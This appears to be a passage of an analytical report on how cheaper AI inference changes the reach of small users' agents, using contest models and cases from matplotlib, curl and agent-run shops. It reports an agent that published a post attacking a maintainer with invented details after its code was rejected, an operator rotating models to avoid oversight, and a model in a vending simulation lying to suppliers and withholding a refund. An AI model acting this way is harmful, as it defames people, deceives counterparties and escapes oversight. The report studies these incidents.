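Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", similar to Toner's adaptation buffer, during which only large organisations have the most capable systems. Regulators can target a few companies during that period, and trusted organisations can work out safety procedures before everyone has the same tools. The window also gives those few companies time to accumulate power.

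The affordability lag is one way to estimate the buffer, but preparation can start earlier if developers foresee a dangerous ability. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Toner took that as the start of the buffer for that ability. If developers forecast an ability a year before release and the lag is 15 months, society has 27 months to prepare.

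The buffer can also end before the hobbyist can afford the agent, because many people have more money than he does. A criminal group with $5,000 a month could pay for a $50-a-day agent on the day of release. It would wait about 13 months for a $1,000-a-day agent at the fivefold rate, compared with 3.1 years for the hobbyist. Open-weight models may reach such a group even sooner. Epoch AI found that these models lagged by four months on average, which corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

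Once a capability spreads, keeping it away from people gets harder every year. Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with enough soil. She would rather use the time to strengthen defences, for example by helping critical infrastructure operators improve their security or stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues likewise argue that controlling which systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

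Some of these projects would take longer than 15 months. Toner doubts that buffers will be long enough if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive together. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already widespread much better at hacking. Anyone who had downloaded one could then use the new ability without waiting for prices to fall.

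## Does cheaper inference widen what a small user's agent can reach?

Once the lens seller can afford to keep a strong agent running, how much the agent can change still depends on the job. Lower token prices widen its reach for some jobs, as the budget argument predicts by assuming that reach grows with spending. For others, the extra computation makes little difference, because rivals can buy it too or because the job depends on something that more computation can't provide.

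### Thresholds and contests

Some jobs take a fixed amount of computation, no matter what anyone else spends. Suppose the seller wants an agent to sort and label 30 years of family photographs, and the job takes 500 of the hundred-turn runs from earlier. On Claude Opus 5.5, at $3.98 a run, it costs $1,990, or about ten months of his $200 monthly budget. If the price falls tenfold, it costs $199, and he can finish it in a month.

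Other jobs are contests, where the result depends on how much an opponent does. The seller would like his listings to appear above those of a large camera chain, and both can have agents testing titles and photographs all month. Economists model such rivalries with a contest success function, which turns each side's effort into a chance of winning. A common version is

chance of winning = aᵐ / (aᵐ + bᵐ)

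where a and b are the amounts of computation the two sides buy, and m is how strongly extra effort affects the result. Say that m is 1, the seller spends $200 and the chain spends $19,800. He comes out on top in 1% of searches. When computation becomes ten times cheaper, a and b both grow tenfold, the tens cancel, and he still wins 1%.

This result depends on the chain spending as much as before. If it buys the same amount of computation as last year and keeps the saving, the seller's share rises to about 9%. The formula also applies only if the ratio between the two efforts decides the outcome. If the absolute gap decides it, cheaper computation favours the chain, because multiplying both efforts by ten also multiplies the gap by ten.

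Many jobs combine a threshold task with a contest. Writing a passable sales email is a threshold task that even cheap models have long been able to do. Getting a stranger to read it is a contest with whoever maintains the spam filter and with everyone else who writes to that stranger.

### What tokens can't buy

The seller owns 40 lenses and has to pack each one himself, so an agent that can write 4,000 listings doesn't give him more to sell. To grow, the shop would need money for stock, suppliers willing to deal with it and buyers who trust it. A bank or an online marketplace will also want to know who is behind an account. Suppose selling one more lens takes $150 of stock, $10 of postage and $2 of tokens. A tenfold fall in token prices would cut the total from $162 to $160.20, a saving of about 1%.

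This is a good reason to expect that cheap inference alone won't turn a hobbyist's agent into a large business, let alone something more dangerous. It protects less against carelessness, because an owner can give an agent his passwords for free, and what they unlock depends more on his position than on his budget.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), by a volunteer maintainer of the free Python plotting library matplotlib, puts the library's downloads at about 130 million a month. If a volunteer on a $20 plan gave an agent the right to approve changes to a library like that, the agent would have far more reach than a rich hobbyist without such access could buy.

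### Defenders get the same discount

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risk, which broadly means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience suits the lens seller's case fairly well, because a bank's payment limit works no matter how much computation the sender can afford.

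In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two explain that their optimism about jobs relies on AI spreading slowly through the economy. Their optimism about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance, or whether attackers or defenders gain more.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. They used contest success functions to build simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both models, growth in investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and suggest that it may help explain the effects of AI that mainly scales up existing capabilities. Cheaper inference almost purely scales up existing capabilities,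 since each side gets more of the same work for its money.

A toy version of the software case shows how the advantage can switch. Suppose a program has 20 undiscovered flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them separately. A side that puts in effort x finds any given flaw with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so with efforts a and d the expected number of usable flaws is

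20 · (1 − e⁻ᵃ) · e⁻ᵈ

Both sides start with an effort of 0.05 and keep their spending constant as computation gets cheaper. The last column shows what happens if the defender doesn't use the cheaper AI.

| Price of computation | Usable flaws, both sides search more | Usable flaws, only the attacker searches more |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ten times cheaper | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| A hundred times cheaper | 0.1 | 18.9 |

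When both sides search more, the first tenfold fall in price helps the attacker, who starts finding flaws that the defender still mostly misses. After another tenfold fall, the defender finds nearly everything and hardly any usable flaws remain. For an attacker who can search only a tenth as much as the defender, the number of usable flaws is lower but follows the same pattern, rising from 0.09 to 0.6 and then falling to 0.05. The attacker's small budget helps protect everyone else here, but the defender's willingness to use the new tools helps more.

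The numbers are invented, and nobody knows where real software lies on this curve. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but people still have to install the fix. GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox relied on the delay before they do. Cheaper tokens can shorten the search for flaws, but they do less to get people to update their browsers sooner.

Some defenders already benefit. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data, knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted bug reports that led to corrections, according to a Swedish news site quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Tsai also quotes Stenberg saying in May 2026 that Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. Volunteers could therefore get a model that they might not have been able to pay for, but a project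 still needs someone with the time to accept the offer and act on the results.

### The matplotlib case

By early 2026, matplotlib's maintainers were struggling to keep up with poor code produced with AI. They required every contribution to have a human who could show that they understood it. In February, an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement. Willison (2026) notes that it was a response to a task labelled "Good first issue". Maintainers set such tasks aside for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing this one up than he would have spent making the change himself.

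Shambaugh saw that the contributor was an AI agent and closed the request. The agent then searched the web for information about him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. He says the post presented invented details as fact.

The agent's owner came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he ran the agent on OpenClaw, with its own accounts, and told it to find software projects and submit code. He rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. He gave it little guidance and claims he neither asked for the post nor read it before it went up. Shambaugh thinks the agent probably wrote the post without being told to. But the owner had told it, in a personality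 file, to hold strong opinions and not to back down, and he left it running for six days after the post appeared.

The agent's owner resembles the careless user in the budget argument, since he seems to have meant no harm and didn't supervise the agent. But his budget is unknown, because he remains anonymous and The Decoder reports no spending figure. The only hint about his budget is a comment in which the agent said it had been told to "not waste tokens arguing" with maintainers. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advises against relying on it.

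The agent's activity allows a rough estimate of its cost. Shambaugh's data show that it worked day and night for 59 hours and that the post appeared eight hours in. Heavy OpenClaw users were paying $25 to $50 a day for a leading model at about that time. At those rates, the first eight hours would have cost $8 to $17 and the full 59 hours $61 to $123, which an ordinary hobbyist could have paid. A cheaper model or a subscription would have cost even less.

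The post itself would have cost even less, about four cents for about 1,500 tokens, not counting the research behind it. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.5. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing his reply. At the $120 an hour that Ord uses for a software engineer's time, one hour costs as much as the output tokens for more than 3,000 such posts.

The agent could publish and be read without anyone's permission, and about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took its side. But it couldn't get its code into matplotlib, because that required a maintainer's approval. The maintainers later decided the change was too fragile to be worth making, so using more computation to argue for it should not have got it accepted.

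A hobbyist can already afford a post that costs four cents, so a further fall in price mainly affects how many agents he can run. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could harm thousands of people. At metered prices in November 2026, $200 bought 1,342 hours of GPT-6 Luna, or about 13 hours for each of a hundred agents. That is longer than MJ Rathbun had been working when it published its post. This compares only cost, and a model from a large company might refuse to write such a post. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse when asked through their websites, though that doesn't help with open models run at home.

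### Who pays to read it?

Something that costs little to send can take the recipient a long time to deal with. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plausible but false bug report costs $1 to produce and takes an hour to disprove. Spending $200 on such reports would take up 200 hours of other people's time, more than a month of full-time work for one person. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the same $200 would take up 2,000 hours.

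curl had this problem for real. In April 2019, the project started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws, with help from the company HackerOne. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that it would close on 31 January 2026 as "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". His announcement, which LWN's *Stenberg* quotes, says that the endless machine-written reports took "a serious mental toll to manage" and sometimes a long time to disprove. He also felt that many reporters were acting in bad faith, since they would argue at length for a supposed flaw but rarely helped to improve curl.

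There were surprisingly few submissions. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reports seven within sixteen hours and 20 since the start of the year, and some may have been honest work. If each had taken a single run of 100 turns, all 20 would have cost about $80 on Opus 5.5 or $3 on GPT-6 Luna. The pressure had been building for much longer than those few weeks, but cost clearly didn't keep the number of submissions down.

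Stenberg's experience is weaker evidence about unattended agents than the matplotlib case. According to LWN, the problem was people who used AI to write reports in the hope of a bounty. They may have been careless about whether the reports were true, but they chose to send them. No one has published what they spent.

Cheaper tokens make that kind of gamble more attractive. If a report costs $1 and a successful one earns $500 (again invented), sending reports pays as long as more than one in 500 succeeds. At ten cents a report, the threshold falls to one in 5,000. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes curl's explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. Without a bounty, a false report earns nothing, however little it costs to send.

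Stenberg had tried gentler measures first. LWN reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped, but not enough, and those he banned could open a new account the next day.

An AI filter gets cheaper at the same rate as the reports, but people still have to deal with the false reports it lets through. If a filter stops 95% of false reports, 50 out of 1,000 reach a person. If senders use a tenfold price fall to send 10,000, 500 reach a person, and the maintainers' time is no cheaper than before. To keep the human workload constant, the filter would have to stop 99.5%. Better models may manage that, but senders can use the same models to write more convincing reports.

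Institutions can also limit an agent's reach by refusing its code, as matplotlib did, or by ending rewards for reported flaws, as curl did. These measures take no computation and work at any token price, but they also hurt honest contributors. People who find real flaws in curl no longer get a reward, and the effort maintainers put into tasks for beginners is wasted when agents take them. Individuals may have no similar protection. Shambaugh can refuse an agent's code, but he can't stop it from writing about him on its own website.

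### Agents that pay their own bills

A user's budget would matter much less if the agent earned money. If its monthly profit before tokens at least covers its token bill, it can run for as long as its business lasts, and the user has to pay only to get it started. This might happen without the seller deciding it, because if automatic top-ups were on, his account would keep buying tokens as long as the shop's takings covered the card payments.

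Falling prices make it easier for the seller to cover his agent's running costs. If he makes $20 on each lens before paying for tokens, he has to sell 144 a month to cover the $2,866 it costs to run Opus 5.5 nonstop. At a tenth of the price, he would need to sell 15. With GPT-6 Luna, which costs $107 a month, he already needs to sell only six. But sellers usually compete for income. If every lens seller runs an equally cheap agent, price competition will shrink the $20 margin, perhaps about as fast as the bill falls.

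The best-known practical test is an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tries out AI agents as business managers. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and staff talked it into discounts. In the second phase, later that year, Anthropic gave the shop newer models and better tools, and it mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. A similar vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 after journalists persuaded its AI agent to give things away.

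Selling snacks at a profit doesn't show that an agent has covered its own costs. The shop would also have had to pay for its tokens and for the people who restocked the shelves. Its customers also mostly worked for the company that made the model. Still, the trials suggest that the gap was closing, and that an agent can lose money when people take advantage of it as well as when it misjudges prices.

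Models have done better in simulations. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model manages an imaginary vending machine for a year, starting with $500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, a gain of roughly $625 a month. Andon Labs found that it had lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never sent. A real business with the same profit could pay to run five copies of GPT-6 Luna nonstop, or Opus 5.5 for about six and a half days a month.
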